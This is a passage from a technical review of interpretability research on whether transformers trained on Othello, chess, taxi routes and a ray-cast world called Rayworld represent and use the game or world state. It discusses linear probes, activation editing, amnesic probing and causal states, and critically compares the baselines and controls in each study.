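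Hewitt and colleagues base the method on "usable information", which measures how much an input helps the best probe of a chosen kind, such as a linear one. This also answers Pimentel and colleagues' argument that an activation can't contain more information than the sentence it came from. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the readable version, but a linear probe can use only the readable one. Hewitt and colleagues add that the gain Pimentel and colleagues proposed is in practice the ordinary comparison of two separate probes, because no probe receives the baseline and the activation together.

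The difference affects comparisons between layers. With separate probes, ELMo's first layer had 0.04 bits more usable information about parts of speech than its second. With conditional probing, using ELMo's context-free word vectors as the baseline, the gap shrank to 0.01 or 0.02 bits, depending on the set of tags. Much of the second layer's apparent disadvantage came from losing information that the word vectors already provided.

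Garg ran the same test on Othello, with disc placement as the baseline and linear probes throughout.

| Labels | Placement alone | Activation alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white | 0.768 | 0.745 | 0.767 |
| Mine/theirs | 0.808 | 0.986 | 0.989 |

Adding the activation gains nothing for the black and white labels, so lost information about placement can't be the only reason the linear probe fell below the floor. For the mine and theirs labels, the activation adds 18 of a possible 19 percentage points.

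Conditional probing doesn't measure the largest gain possible, however, so it can't distinguish a worse representation from less informative data. In Garg's experiment with noisy studies, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 on the new data, and the headroom, estimated with the same linear models, fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The drop in gain alone looks like a failure of the network, but the ratio of gain to headroom is about 0.95 in both cases.

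### Input baselines in other games and tasks

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* compares linear probes with an input baseline on a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, playing simple two-player games in which each player repeatedly chooses A or B. The probes used the model's activations to predict how often the opponent plays A, which of two described types the opponent is, and the game's Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone). The baseline was a linear model trained on the facts in the prompt, including the payoffs and all previous moves.

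The baseline did almost as well as the probe on the opponent's strategy, because the share of past rounds in which the opponent chose A is already a good estimate of it. On the equilibrium and the opponent's type, the baseline did no better than chance, while the probe did well above chance. The researchers take this as evidence that the language model itself transforms the observations into estimates of these quantities.

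But this baseline is weaker than Garg's floors, because it uses only linear models and both targets are nonlinear functions of the prompt. It shows that a linear probe could not have computed the answers from a plain record of the game. It leaves open how well a simple nonlinear shortcut would do, and whether an untrained network would mix the inputs in a way that also makes the answers partly readable.

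Researchers can sometimes calculate a floor instead of fitting one. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, processed about 4,000 invented logs of login sessions, in which three failed attempts lock the account and logging out resets the count. The logs never stated whether the account was locked, but the events determined it. A linear probe identified the session's state, one of six, 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a predictor that used only the log text.

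The more revealing test used only the points in the logs where the same events in a different order could have led to a different state. Any predictor given only how often each event occurred, not their order, can get at most 60.4% of these cases right. The probe got 80.8%, so the activations must contain some information about order. The floor is 0.604 and the ceiling is 1, since the ordered events determine the state, so U is (0.808 − 0.604) / (1 − 0.604), or about 0.52.

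Despite that average, the probe could not distinguish two failed attempts from a locked account. When those were the only two choices, it was right 50.8% of the time, which is about chance. The headroom it recovered must have come from distinguishing other states.

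## Chess: accurate probes and boards the model may not use

Two studies of chess-playing transformers differ on whether the networks use the board that a probe reads from them. In 2024, Karvonen removed pieces from the encoded board, and the networks mostly stopped outputting moves for those pieces. In 2026, Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the probed boards have no causal role in most of the networks they trained.

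### Removing a piece

Editing activations along probe directions had worked on the Othello-GPT trained on random games, but poorly on the version trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that the human games had been too few. He trained two chess networks, with 8 and 16 blocks, on 16 million games from the website Lichess, about 120 times the number of human Othello games. The networks made legal moves 99.6% and 99.8% of the time and scored 46% and 64% against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win. None of 100 sampled games matched a training game by the tenth turn, so the networks were not replaying memorised games.

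The best linear probes got 99.1% of squares right on the smaller network and 99.6% on the larger one, compared with about 75% without training. Accuracy peaked after the sixth of the 8 blocks and the twelfth of the 16. Karvonen fitted separate probes for White's and Black's moves, so although he calls the labels "mine" and "yours", "mine" always means the same colour within each set of probes. Black and white labels would have scored just as well, so the result doesn't show which scheme the networks use.

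To test whether the networks use the board, he took 5,000 positions and, in each, found a piece that the network was about to move. He subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square from the activations, leaving the move record unchanged. He then sampled five moves and checked whether each was legal with and without the piece on the board.

| Network | Activations | Legal on the original board | Legal with the piece removed |
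|---|---|---|---|
| 8 blocks | Unedited | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 blocks | Edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |
| 16 blocks | Unedited | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 blocks | Edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The last column alone is weak evidence. Most of a network's other moves stay legal when one piece disappears, so an edit that only suppressed the planned move would also score well. The column for the original board helps to rule this out. In the larger network, at least 92.0 − 85.4 = 6.6% of the moves were legal only because the piece was gone, for example because another piece moved onto its square. The unedited network made illegal moves only 0.1% of the time, so suppressing one move could not have produced so many moves that were illegal on the original board.

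The edits were imprecise, since removing one pawn also made other pawns less distinct to the probe. Karvonen reports no comparison with random directions, but the later paper *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) does. It used a probe's vectors to remove pieces from the board represented in the activations of a 12-block network trained on 94 million Lichess games. After these edits, the probability the network gave to moves that were legal without the piece rose from 41% to 89%. The network's top choice stayed the same 0.05% of the time with the probe's vectors, compared with 98.75% with random vectors of the same length.

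### Playing to mislead the probe

Balogh and Jelasity tested whether networks use the board without editing anything. They trained a 12-block network for each combination of six sets of games and four training objectives, 24 networks in all. Three sets contained random legal games, and the other three contained games by people or chess engines. The first objective was ordinary next-token prediction, and the second was to spread probability evenly over all legal continuations. The other two added a linear board probe, trained jointly with the network, to each of these. For networks trained without a probe, they froze the network after training and then fitted one.

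If a network chooses its moves using the board that the probe reads, it should be more likely to make an illegal move when that board is badly wrong. An opponent can exploit this by always playing the legal move that gives the probe the highest loss. If the network does depend on the probed board, this opponent should provoke more illegal replies than one that moves at random.

Each test game started with ten moves from a training game. The opponent then played legal moves as White, and the network replied with its top choice. The opponent succeeded if the network made an illegal move or declared the game over too early. The strongest opponent, used for comparison, chose the move that maximized the probability of the network's most likely illegal reply.

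The table shows results for the network trained by next-token prediction on ten million random games. The last column is the success rate divided by the average length.

| How the opponent chose its moves | Games with an error | Average length in moves | Errors per 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of an illegal reply | 97.2% | 51.5 | 1.9 |
| At random | 67.3% | 106.5 | 0.6 |
| Highest probe loss | 54.1% | 43.9 | 1.2 |
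| Least likely move, according to the network | 51.6% | 96.7 | 0.5 |
| Most likely legal move, according to the network | 17.2% | 46.7 | 0.4 |

Balogh and Jelasity interpret the probe-based opponent's low success rate, 54% compared with 67% for random moves, as a sign of a weak causal link. They also checked that this opponent did increase the probe's errors. They found the same ranking in a second set of 24 networks with a different design, LLaMA, where the rates were 53% and 70%.

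But the success rate also depends on how long the games last. Games against the random opponent were more than twice as long as games against the probe-based one, so the network had more chances to make a mistake. Per move, the probe-based opponent provoked errors about twice as often.

No training game had more than 150 moves, and Balogh and Jelasity found that many of their networks suddenly became unreliable beyond that length. In their breakdown of the errors, illegal moves and false endings account for 52 of the 54 percentage points for the probe-based opponent, but only 26 of the 67 for the random one. They don't explain the shortfall, but errors after move 150 may be part of it. Within the breakdown, the probe-based opponent caused more errors of both kinds than the random one.

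The comparison of success rates is therefore poor evidence that the network ignores the board. The higher error rate per move doesn't show that it uses the board either, because moves that mislead the probe may lead to unusual positions, where the network would do badly anyway. The difference in error rate also shrinks with a joint probe, to 0.78 errors per 100 moves against 0.65 for random moves.

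Joint training made the board easier to read without making the network follow the rules more reliably. It raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% to almost 100% on this set of games, but the strongest opponent still succeeded 97.6% of the time.

### Agreement between the probe and the output

Balogh and Jelasity also compared three sets of moves in each position: those legal on the true board, those legal on the probed board, and those to which the network gives a probability of at least 1%. They measured the overlap between two sets A and B as

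|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of moves in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For example, suppose 30 moves are legal, and the network gives at least 1% to 24 of them and to one illegal move. The overlap is 24/31, or 0.77.

They plotted these overlaps move by move for 15,000 test games. The networks' moves matched the true legal moves better after training on random games than after training on human or engine games, and training on all the legal continuations improved the match. For every network, its own moves and the moves legal on the probed board differed clearly in how well they matched the true ones. The difference was most striking with next-token training and a joint probe, where the moves legal on the probed board always agreed with the true ones, but the network's own moves overlapped much less with either set.

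Overlap can be low even when the network is using the probed board. A network trained on good play may give a bad move less than 1% probability even if its activations fully determine that the move is legal. Davis and colleagues' network gave its most likely move about 60% of the probability on average, leaving about 40% for all the others. This is less of a problem with random games, where every legal move is equally likely. A better measure for human games would be the share of the network's predicted moves that are illegal on the probed board.

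Balogh and Jelasity did something similar for the illegal moves that the probe-based opponent provoked. If the network had followed a mistaken board, those moves should be legal on the probed board. Only 14% were for the next-token network trained on ten million random games, and 5% for its jointly trained counterpart. (The paper's running text describes these figures the other way round, as the share that is also illegal on the probed board, but only the table's caption fits the argument.)

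This suggests, more strongly than the success rates do, that mistakes in the probed board did not cause most of the illegal moves. It doesn't show that the network ignores the board, because a network could have the right board and apply the rules badly. Balogh and Jelasity found that two kinds of error were always among the most common. One was trying to move a piece that had no legal move, for example because the move would not stop a check. The other was a mixed group that included illegal castling and jumping over pieces. They note that the only errors clearly attributable to a wrong board are moving from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece.

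### How far the two studies conflict

The training games explain little of the disagreement, since one of Balogh and Jelasity's six sets is the collection of Lichess games that Karvonen used. The layer matters more. Karvonen's main edits covered several layers, while Balogh and Jelasity fitted their probes to the last layer, after which only the output map remains. Karvonen also tried editing one layer at a time in the 8-block network:

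| Edit after block | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

Without any edit the figure was 41.0%, so editing after the last block had almost no effect. Testing only that layer would have suggested that the network didn't use the board, although edits after the fifth block worked well.

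Davis and colleagues trained a network closer to Balogh and Jelasity's, with the same number of blocks, the same activation size and nearly the same vocabulary. In a preprint of *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026), probes read the board best after blocks 7 and 8, but edits worked best between blocks 3 and 7 and became less effective in later blocks. The preprint's explanation is that late edits fail because the network has already used the board.

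The same explanation fits another finding by Balogh and Jelasity. At the last layer, they compared the direction that most reduces the next-token loss with the one that most reduces the probe's loss. The average cosine between them was at most 0.034 in all 24 networks, so they were almost perpendicular. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the two tasks rely on independent parts of the activation. That may be true of the last layer, but a network that used the board in its middle layers and then encoded its move in other directions would give the same result.

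The two studies also used different encodings. Balogh and Jelasity fitted one probe to both players' moves, with black and white labels. A linear probe of this kind failed to tell the colours apart on Othello-GPT. Balogh and Jelasity's probe, fitted to their next-token Lichess network, got 97.0% of all squares right and 91.8% of the squares where there was a piece or the probe predicted one. The chess network must therefore encode absolute colours at least partly, perhaps because chess pieces never change colour.

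Still, 97.0% accuracy leaves about 1.9 wrong squares per board, compared with 0.6 and 0.3 for Karvonen's two networks and 2.9 for the next-token network trained on ten million random games. Probe errors may cause some of the disagreement between probe and output, but they can't explain the results for the almost perfect joint probes.

Finally, Karvonen measured whether a typical edit changes the next move, while Balogh and Jelasity searched for failures over whole games. A network can use the board in ordinary positions and still fail in unusual ones. Against the next-token Lichess network, the strongest opponent succeeded in about 39% of games that started from familiar openings and 86% of those that started with 60 random moves.

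The results are therefore mostly compatible. Karvonen's edits, together with Davis and colleagues' random control, are good evidence that some chess networks use a board encoded in their middle layers. Balogh and Jelasity show that their networks don't follow the rules reliably, and that an accurate board in the last layer doesn't prevent illegal moves. Editing the middle layers of their 24 networks would directly test whether those networks use the board.

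### Erasing information from the activations

Another way to test for use is to erase a property from the activations and check whether the network's predictions get worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this method to the language model BERT. If a probe reads a property along a direction w, the activation without that direction is

h̃ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

Other directions may still encode the property, so Elazar and colleagues fitted a new probe to what was left, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe beat the most-common-class baseline by more than one percentage point. They then ran the rest of the network on the altered activations.

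One control is to remove the same number of random directions, as in the Sudoku experiments. The other is to give the true labels back to the network and retrain its last step to use them, which shows whether losing the property explains the damage.

The table shows some of the results for BERT's last layer. The original words were visible in the input, and BERT predicted 94% of them correctly before any removal.

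| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common class | Words right, property removed | Words right, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could read where phrases start, but removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt performance.

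The choice of layer also matters. When the word to be predicted was hidden, removing information about where phrases start did the most damage in the fifth and seventh of BERT's 12 layers, though the damage was small. Later layers sometimes recovered the removed information.

Removing too much is another risk. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments. For two properties, random removal did more damage than targeted removal. In one case, the repeated fitting called for 779 projections of a 768-dimensional activation, and word accuracy fell to 8.7% after targeted removal and 4.7% after random removal. When both removals destroy nearly everything, we learn little about the property by comparing them.

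Mean projection, which removes one direction per class based on the class averages, gave better results. Removing the 12 parts of speech this way lowered word accuracy to 86.9%, compared with 94.1% after removing random directions. BERT's last step therefore uses part of speech, but much of the damage in the original experiment probably came from losing other information. A third method, LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, gave similar results.

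Erasing a whole chess board would run into the same problem. One-hot chess boards vary in 734 dimensions, while the activations have 768 in Balogh and Jelasity's networks and 512 in Karvonen's, so removing the board could remove nearly everything else. Erasing one square at a time would remove at most 12 dimensions, one fewer than the number of labels. If the network uses the information about that square, erasing it should lead to more illegal moves involving the square, but few additional illegal moves elsewhere. Neither study tried this.

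Such a test would complement Karvonen's edits. Barez and colleagues explain that erasing information tests whether the network's behaviour depends on it, while inserting information tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour.

### Different routes to the same position

If two lists of moves lead to the same chess position, including details such as castling rights, the same continuations are legal after both. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this into a test they call sequence compression, which needs no probe.

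They sample two histories that lead to the same state and let the network generate 30 continuations of the first, using only tokens with a probability above 1%. The pair scores 1 if every token in those continuations also has a probability above 1% when they follow the second history, and 0 otherwise. A companion test, sequence distinction, checks whether the network separates histories that lead to different states. Its recall is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the network also treats as distinguishing.

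They trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan and also tested the two versions of Othello-GPT. A linear probe on the last layer of the taxi networks predicted the current intersection.

| Training data | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, shortest routes with varying traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
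| Taxi, random routes | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | – | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | – | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A probe on an untrained taxi network was 10% accurate, so the trained networks had learned a lot about location. But they still often treated two routes to the same place differently.

The two results are compatible because a probe uses only a small part of the activation. If W(h₁ − h₂) = 0, a linear probe with weights W gives the same output for the activations h₁ and h₂, however much they differ in other directions. The output map can still depend on those differences, so a probe can place two histories at the same intersection while the network predicts different turns.

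However, the compression score exaggerates small differences. If each continuation has 50 tokens, a pair has to pass 1,500 checks. With independent errors, a network that failed one check in 2,000 would score about 0.47. The network trained on random routes scored 1.00 when Vafa and colleagues checked only the next token, so its score of 0.50 doesn't mean that half its predictions are inconsistent. Balogh and Jelasity also criticise the 1% threshold as arbitrary. A legal but weak Othello move could have a probability of 1.1% after one order of moves and 0.9% after another.

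In a second experiment, which needs no threshold, Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the networks' choices with random legal ones and let the networks continue. With 10% of moves replaced, the championship Othello network completed only 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the network trained on random games. With 1% of turns replaced, the taxi network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% valid journeys to 69%. The network trained on random routes still produced valid journeys 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced, which suggests that its inconsistencies were minor. Walker and Lyons cite this work as a reason to test directly whether a network can output the state, instead of only scoring its next moves.

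Davis and colleagues compared chess activations directly. They selected positions that at least ten different sequences had reached, out of 200,000 move sequences. They measured the cosine similarity between activations for the same position and subtracted the average similarity of random pairs. The difference was 0.04 before the first block, 0.49 after the sixth and 0.70 after the last.

Davis and colleagues conclude that the residual stream is path-independent, but their test shows only that activations for the same position are more alike than random pairs. Identical activations would have a similarity of 1, and they don't report the average for random pairs, so it's unclear how close the network comes to path independence.

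Complete path independence would not be ideal for a network trained on human games, because the moves leading to a position contain clues about the players' skill, which help to predict their next moves. A linear probe on Karvonen's larger network could tell weak players from strong ones 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network.

Random pairs are also an easy baseline. Sequences that lead to the same position usually contain many of the same moves in a different order, so a network that only kept a list of the moves played would produce similar activations for them. A stricter baseline would use pairs of sequences that have the same length, last move and most of the same earlier moves, but lead to different boards.

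## Othello with changed rules, and Rayworld: decoding without control

*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) describes a variant of Othello in which linear probes read the board perfectly from a trained network, but every attempt to edit that board fails. Studies of edits are hard to compare because their networks, training data and editing methods all differ. Brodjian and colleagues trained the same eight-block transformer on every environment, changing only the environment and the transformer's input and output layers.

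### Four versions of Othello

They combined two changes to the rules, which gives four games:

- **Standard.** The ordinary rules apply, and an average of 2.2 discs flip per move.
- **Adjacent-flip.** A player may place a disc on any empty square next to one of their own, including diagonally. Trapped discs still flip, but only 0.27 per move.
- **Adjacent-noflip.** Placement works the same way, but discs never change colour.
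- **Standard-noflip.** A move must trap opposing discs, but they don't flip.

In standard-noflip, every game fills the board with the same checkerboard pattern. The four starting discs already alternate in colour. All the discs on a checkerboard's diagonal have the same colour, so a player can trap discs only along a row or column, and only one at a time. The new disc therefore lands two squares from another of the player's discs, where the pattern has the same colour.

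Each square can therefore hold only one colour, so a linear probe needs to read only whether the square is occupied and whose turn it is to label it mine, theirs or empty.

### Scoring the probes and the edits

Probe Skill compares a probe's loss with that of a trivial predictor that ignores the network:

Probe Skill = 1 − L_probe / L_trivial

For boards, the loss is the error rate, and the trivial predictor always predicts each square's most common label. If that prediction is wrong half the time, a Probe Skill of 0.975 corresponds to an accuracy of about 98.8%. For continuous targets, Probe Skill is the share of variance explained.

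To score edits, Brodjian and colleagues changed the true state in an ordinary program and computed the correct next output for the old and new states. In Othello, each of the 1,000 test cases flips one disc after 20 moves. The correct output gives equal probability to every legal move.

The Edit Index covers only the squares whose legality changes:

Edit Index = (d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new)

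Here d_old and d_new are the root-mean-square distances from the edited network's prediction to the correct outputs for the old and new states. The index is +1 if the prediction matches the new state and −1 if it matches the old one.

Edit Fidelity covers the whole output. It is the share by which the edit reduces the error relative to the new state's correct output:

Edit Fidelity = 1 − (error with the edit) / (error without it)

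Suppose a flip makes C3 illegal and G4 legal, so that there are ten legal moves both before and after it. The correct probability falls from 0.1 to 0 for C3 and rises from 0 to 0.1 for G4. If the edited network assigns 0.02 to C3 and 0.08 to G4, then d_new is 0.02, d_old is 0.08 and the index is +0.6. If its other predictions are exact, and its unedited prediction matched the old state, the fidelity is 0.8. If the edit also moves 0.06 of probability from one of the other legal moves to another, the index stays at +0.6 but the fidelity drops to 0.37.

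Brodjian and colleagues count an edit as successful if the index is at least 0.4 and the fidelity at least 0.25.

### Three ways to edit

The first two editors use the probes. For an activation h, a target state s* and a linear probe Wh + b, the pseudoinverse editor computes

h* = h + αW⁺(s* − Wh − b)

where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. With α = 1, this is the smallest change that moves the probe's output exactly to the target. Gradient steering follows Li and colleagues' method for nonlinear probes, with 100 steps at each edited layer.

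The third editor, the inverse map, doesn't use a probe. It is a small network g with one hidden layer, trained on the same pairs of states and activations to predict the activation from the state. To make an edit, it replaces the whole activation after one block:

h* = g(s*)

All three editors change only the latest position in the input. Brodjian and colleagues report each editor's score at its best layer and, for the first two, its best strength. When they chose these settings on separate cases, no score changed by more than 0.1.

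### Perfect decoding without control

The first three number columns show the Probe Skill of linear probes, and the last three show the Edit Index.

| Rules | Move list only | Untrained network | Trained network | Pseudoinverse | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.792 | 0.577 | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent-flip | 0.888 | 0.674 | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
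| Adjacent-noflip | 0.988 | 0.581 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard-noflip | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

The two rule sets with the highest Probe Skill are the ones where every editor fails. Such scores mean little, because a linear probe can read the standard-noflip board just as well from the move list or an untrained network.

Garg's normalised score, the share of headroom a probe recovers, gives a better ranking. Rescaling the accuracies doesn't change the score, so Probe Skill can be used directly in the formula, with the move-list probe as the floor. This gives (0.975 − 0.792) / (1 − 0.792) = 0.88 for standard Othello, 0.53 for adjacent-flip and 0 for adjacent-noflip. Standard-noflip has no headroom, so it has no score. The edits get worse in the same order.

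The move-list probe is a stricter baseline than disc placement, which was about 80% accurate. Assuming the trivial guess is wrong on half the squares, the move-list probe gets about 90% of standard Othello squares right.

The failure on standard-noflip is unsurprising, because legal moves there depend only on which squares are occupied and whose turn it is. Representing colour separately from the square would not help the network predict them. No training game shows what would happen if a square held the other colour.

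Adjacent-noflip is different because its legal moves do depend on the colours. The network's loss is within 0.002 nats of the best possible, so it must use the colours in some form. The failed edits therefore don't show that the network doesn't use the board.

Two further tests support this. No legal game can reach an adjacent-noflip board with a single flipped disc, because the number of moves fixes how many discs each player has. When Brodjian and colleagues swapped the colours of two discs to give a reachable board, the inverse map scored +0.88, although both probe-based editors still failed. They also fitted an inverse map only to activations after 20 moves, and it could flip single discs with an index of +0.86, even though the resulting boards were unreachable. The same map worked after 18 or 22 moves but not after 19 or 21, when the other player is to move.

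A possible explanation is that later blocks look up a disc's colour at the position of the move that placed it, instead of relying on a board at the latest position. They could do this because, without flips, the colour never changes. Writing the edit at both positions raised the original inverse map's index to +0.40, which fits this explanation, but it was still not a reliable way to set the board.

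In standard Othello, the inverse map succeeds only after the fourth and fifth blocks. The probe is most accurate after the eighth, but the inverse map gives much worse output there than making no edit. Hazineh and colleagues had found the same mismatch in late layers, and Brodjian and colleagues add evidence about its cause. When they stopped attention to earlier positions from the seventh block on, the loss rose by only 0.013 nats, compared with more than 0.25 when they stopped it from the fifth block on. By the end of the fifth block, the latest position evidently holds most of what the network needs from the moves.

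### Rayworld

Brodjian and colleagues designed Rayworld to be closer to video. Two discs move at constant velocity in a flat, trapezoidal space, and an observer sends out a fan of 128 rays. Each ray returns the brightness of the first disc it hits, or 0 if it hits neither. The network receives these rows of 128 numbers and predicts the next row. The true state is eight numbers, the position and velocity of each disc. The rows don't include a disc's distance directly, but a closer disc covers more rays and can hide the other.

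An edit moves one disc to a random free place and keeps its velocity. The table shows results for several versions. With smooth shading, a disc fades towards its edges, so small movements change the brightness of every ray that hits it.

| Version and probe target | Probe Skill, linear | Pseudoinverse | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 rays, positions and velocities | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
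| Smooth shading, positions and velocities | 0.962 | −0.09 | −0.19 | +0.67 |
| Five observers, positions and velocities | 0.979 | +0.02 | −0.10 | +0.60 |
| 5 rays, positions and velocities | 0.850 | +0.14 | −0.10 | +0.81 |
| 5 rays, categories | 0.926 | +0.51 | +0.60 | +0.91 |

Editing continuous positions with the probe failed in every fixed-viewpoint version, while editing with the inverse map always succeeded. After a probe-based edit at α = 1, the linear probe reads the disc at exactly its new position, but the predicted frame doesn't show it there.

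In Othello, edits worked best where the probe recovered the most headroom. This did not hold in Rayworld with smooth shading, where training raised the linear probe's skill from 0.62 to 0.96 but edits based on the probe still failed.

A bad choice of direction could have explained these failures, as it probably did for the least-squares probe on Mess3. Brodjian and colleagues therefore also edited along the directions in which the average activation shifts when a disc moves, and the best index was −0.02.

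Gradient steering worked better when the targets were categories instead of positions. On the network with 8 rays, a probe for positions had a skill of 0.886, but steering with these targets scored −0.07. A probe for the cells of a simple 6×5 grid had a skill of only 0.466, but steering scored +0.35. Steering scored +0.59 with the categories in the table, which describe the group of neighbouring rays a disc lights up. Edits therefore worked best when the target matched what the observer can see, and the more accurate probe did not give the better edits.

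### What a successful inverse map shows

An inverse map, like a flexible probe, can perform computation that the network itself does not. In Rayworld, it could learn what a disc at a given position looks like and write that image into the activation. The predicted frame would then be correct even if the network had never represented the disc's position.

There is good evidence that this is roughly what happens. Brodjian and colleagues applied the network's output layer directly to the activations after each block. A rough version of the next frame appeared after the third block, and most of the frame after the fifth. The inverse map starts to succeed at about the same depth, and it works even after the last block, with an index of +0.55. Only a linear output layer follows that block, so the map must have done nearly all of the conversion from positions to a picture.

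They also trained a network, the same size as the inverse map, to draw the next frame from the state without the transformer. It scored +0.61, compared with +0.59 for the inverse map.

The inverse map does more than retrieve stored examples, since averaging the activations of the ten training states closest to the target gave an index of only +0.33. At the layer where its edits worked best, the map explained 34% of the variance in the activations, so most of what the activations contain is not needed to change the next frame.

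The same test is more informative in Othello because the map works after the fourth and fifth blocks but fails after the eighth. At those two earlier points, the model still has to turn the board into legal moves, so the map's success there is evidence that the later blocks use a board.

The Rayworld edits also don't last. In 32 test cases, the index was +0.61 on the edited frame but −0.63 one step later, because the network again received the original frames, which show the disc on its old path. To make an edit persist, Brodjian and colleagues had to work out where the moved disc would have been in each earlier frame and generate those frames with the inverse map. This was possible because the discs move in straight lines, which are easy to trace backwards.

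### Causal states

Brodjian and colleagues use causal states to propose why a network would represent the board but not the positions of two discs. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) put two histories in the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. Coin tosses have one causal state, since no history changes the odds. A sequence that endlessly repeats 01 has two, one for histories that end in 0 and one for those that end in 1.

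Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that causal states are the unique smallest summary of the history that predicts as well as the full history. A network can therefore predict optimally without keeping any distinction that the causal states leave out.

In Othello, the board and the player to move determine which moves can follow, so two histories that lead to the same position always share a causal state. The causal state may be coarser than the board. In standard-noflip, it depends only on the occupied squares and the turn.

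Brodjian and colleagues suggest that complicated rules leave fewer summaries that are simpler than the board but predict as well as the board does. They also suggest that the causal state in Rayworld is coarser than the discs' positions and velocities, and that the network uses a shortcut, predicting the next frame by shifting recent ones.

The version with five observers is a problem for this account. A nonlinear probe can read the discs' state from its raw frames alone with a skill of 0.98. Discs in clearly different places also produce different future frames, so the causal states must separate them. Probe-based edits still failed. Causal states determine which histories an optimal network must distinguish, but not how it encodes the distinction. The network could use a coordinate that a probe can edit, or a picture of the next frame plus a record of earlier ones.

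### Changing the viewpoint

Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, extend the definition to systems with inputs from outside. Two histories x and x′ now share a causal state if they give the same predictions for every possible sequence of future inputs u:

P(future outputs | x, u) = P(future outputs | x′, u) for all u

Allowing more inputs can split causal states but never merge them, because two histories must then meet more conditions to share a state. Suppose two histories leave a disc at different distances, but it would look the same from the front in every future frame. With a fixed front view, the histories share a causal state. If a later view could be from the side, the frames that follow could differ, so the histories would belong to different causal states.

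Brodjian and colleagues used this to make Rayworld's state more editable. They drew each frame from a different viewpoint and had the network process one frame before receiving the next viewpoint. In the one-step version, the prediction could use only the activations at that frame's position and the new viewpoint, so those activations had to contain whatever any viewpoint might require. In the full-history version, the prediction could also use all the earlier frames.

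| Network with 8 rays | Pseudoinverse | Gradient steering |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed viewpoint | +0.21 | −0.07 |
| Unknown next viewpoint, full history | −0.79 | −0.61 |
| Unknown next viewpoint, one step | +0.55 | +0.42 |

Both probe-based edits of continuous positions now succeeded. With 128 rays, the gains were smaller, to +0.20 and +0.14.

The result fits the theory, but the one-step version both makes the network prepare for unknown viewpoints and makes the edited position the only route from the history to the prediction. The second change alone could make edits more effective, because the network can no longer use earlier frames that conflict with them. The lack of this restriction could also explain why the full-history version did so badly. A network with a fixed viewpoint and the same one-step restriction would separate the two explanations, but Brodjian and colleagues don't report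 one.

### One network for several rule sets

Each of these networks learned a single set of rules. For *MetaOthello*, researchers trained networks on equal mixtures of two games without telling them which game a sequence came from. They combined ordinary Othello with NoMidFlip, in which only the two outermost discs of a trapped line flip, and with two other games:

- **DelFlank.** Players place discs next to their own, and trapped discs disappear.
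- **Iago.** The rules are those of ordinary Othello, but a scrambled vocabulary assigns different tokens to the squares.

The researchers fitted a linear probe for each game and compared the directions for the same label on the same square. They then looked for the rotation that best lined up the two sets of directions.

| Compared with ordinary Othello | Average cosine | After the best rotation |
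|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip, early and late layers | about 0.95 | up to 0.05 higher |
| DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Iago | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Random directions | 0.03 | 0.68 |

The random baseline is high because there are only 192 directions in a 512-dimensional space. If both sets consisted of perpendicular directions of equal length, a rotation could match them exactly even if they were unrelated. A cosine of 0.90 after rotation is therefore weaker evidence that the sets are related than it seems.

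The evidence for Iago is stronger. The researchers fitted one rotation to pairs of activations from the two games. They then ran new ordinary Othello games through the network and rotated the activations after one block. The network predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly, except when they rotated the activations after the last block.

They also used the probe from one game to edit boards in the other, and this worked nearly as well as using that game's own probe. They conclude that the games share a board representation. For DelFlank, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a direction with a cosine of 0.67 to the correct one still moves the activation 67% as far along the correct direction, and they added it at all eight layers. They acknowledge that adding it at every layer may push the activations too hard.

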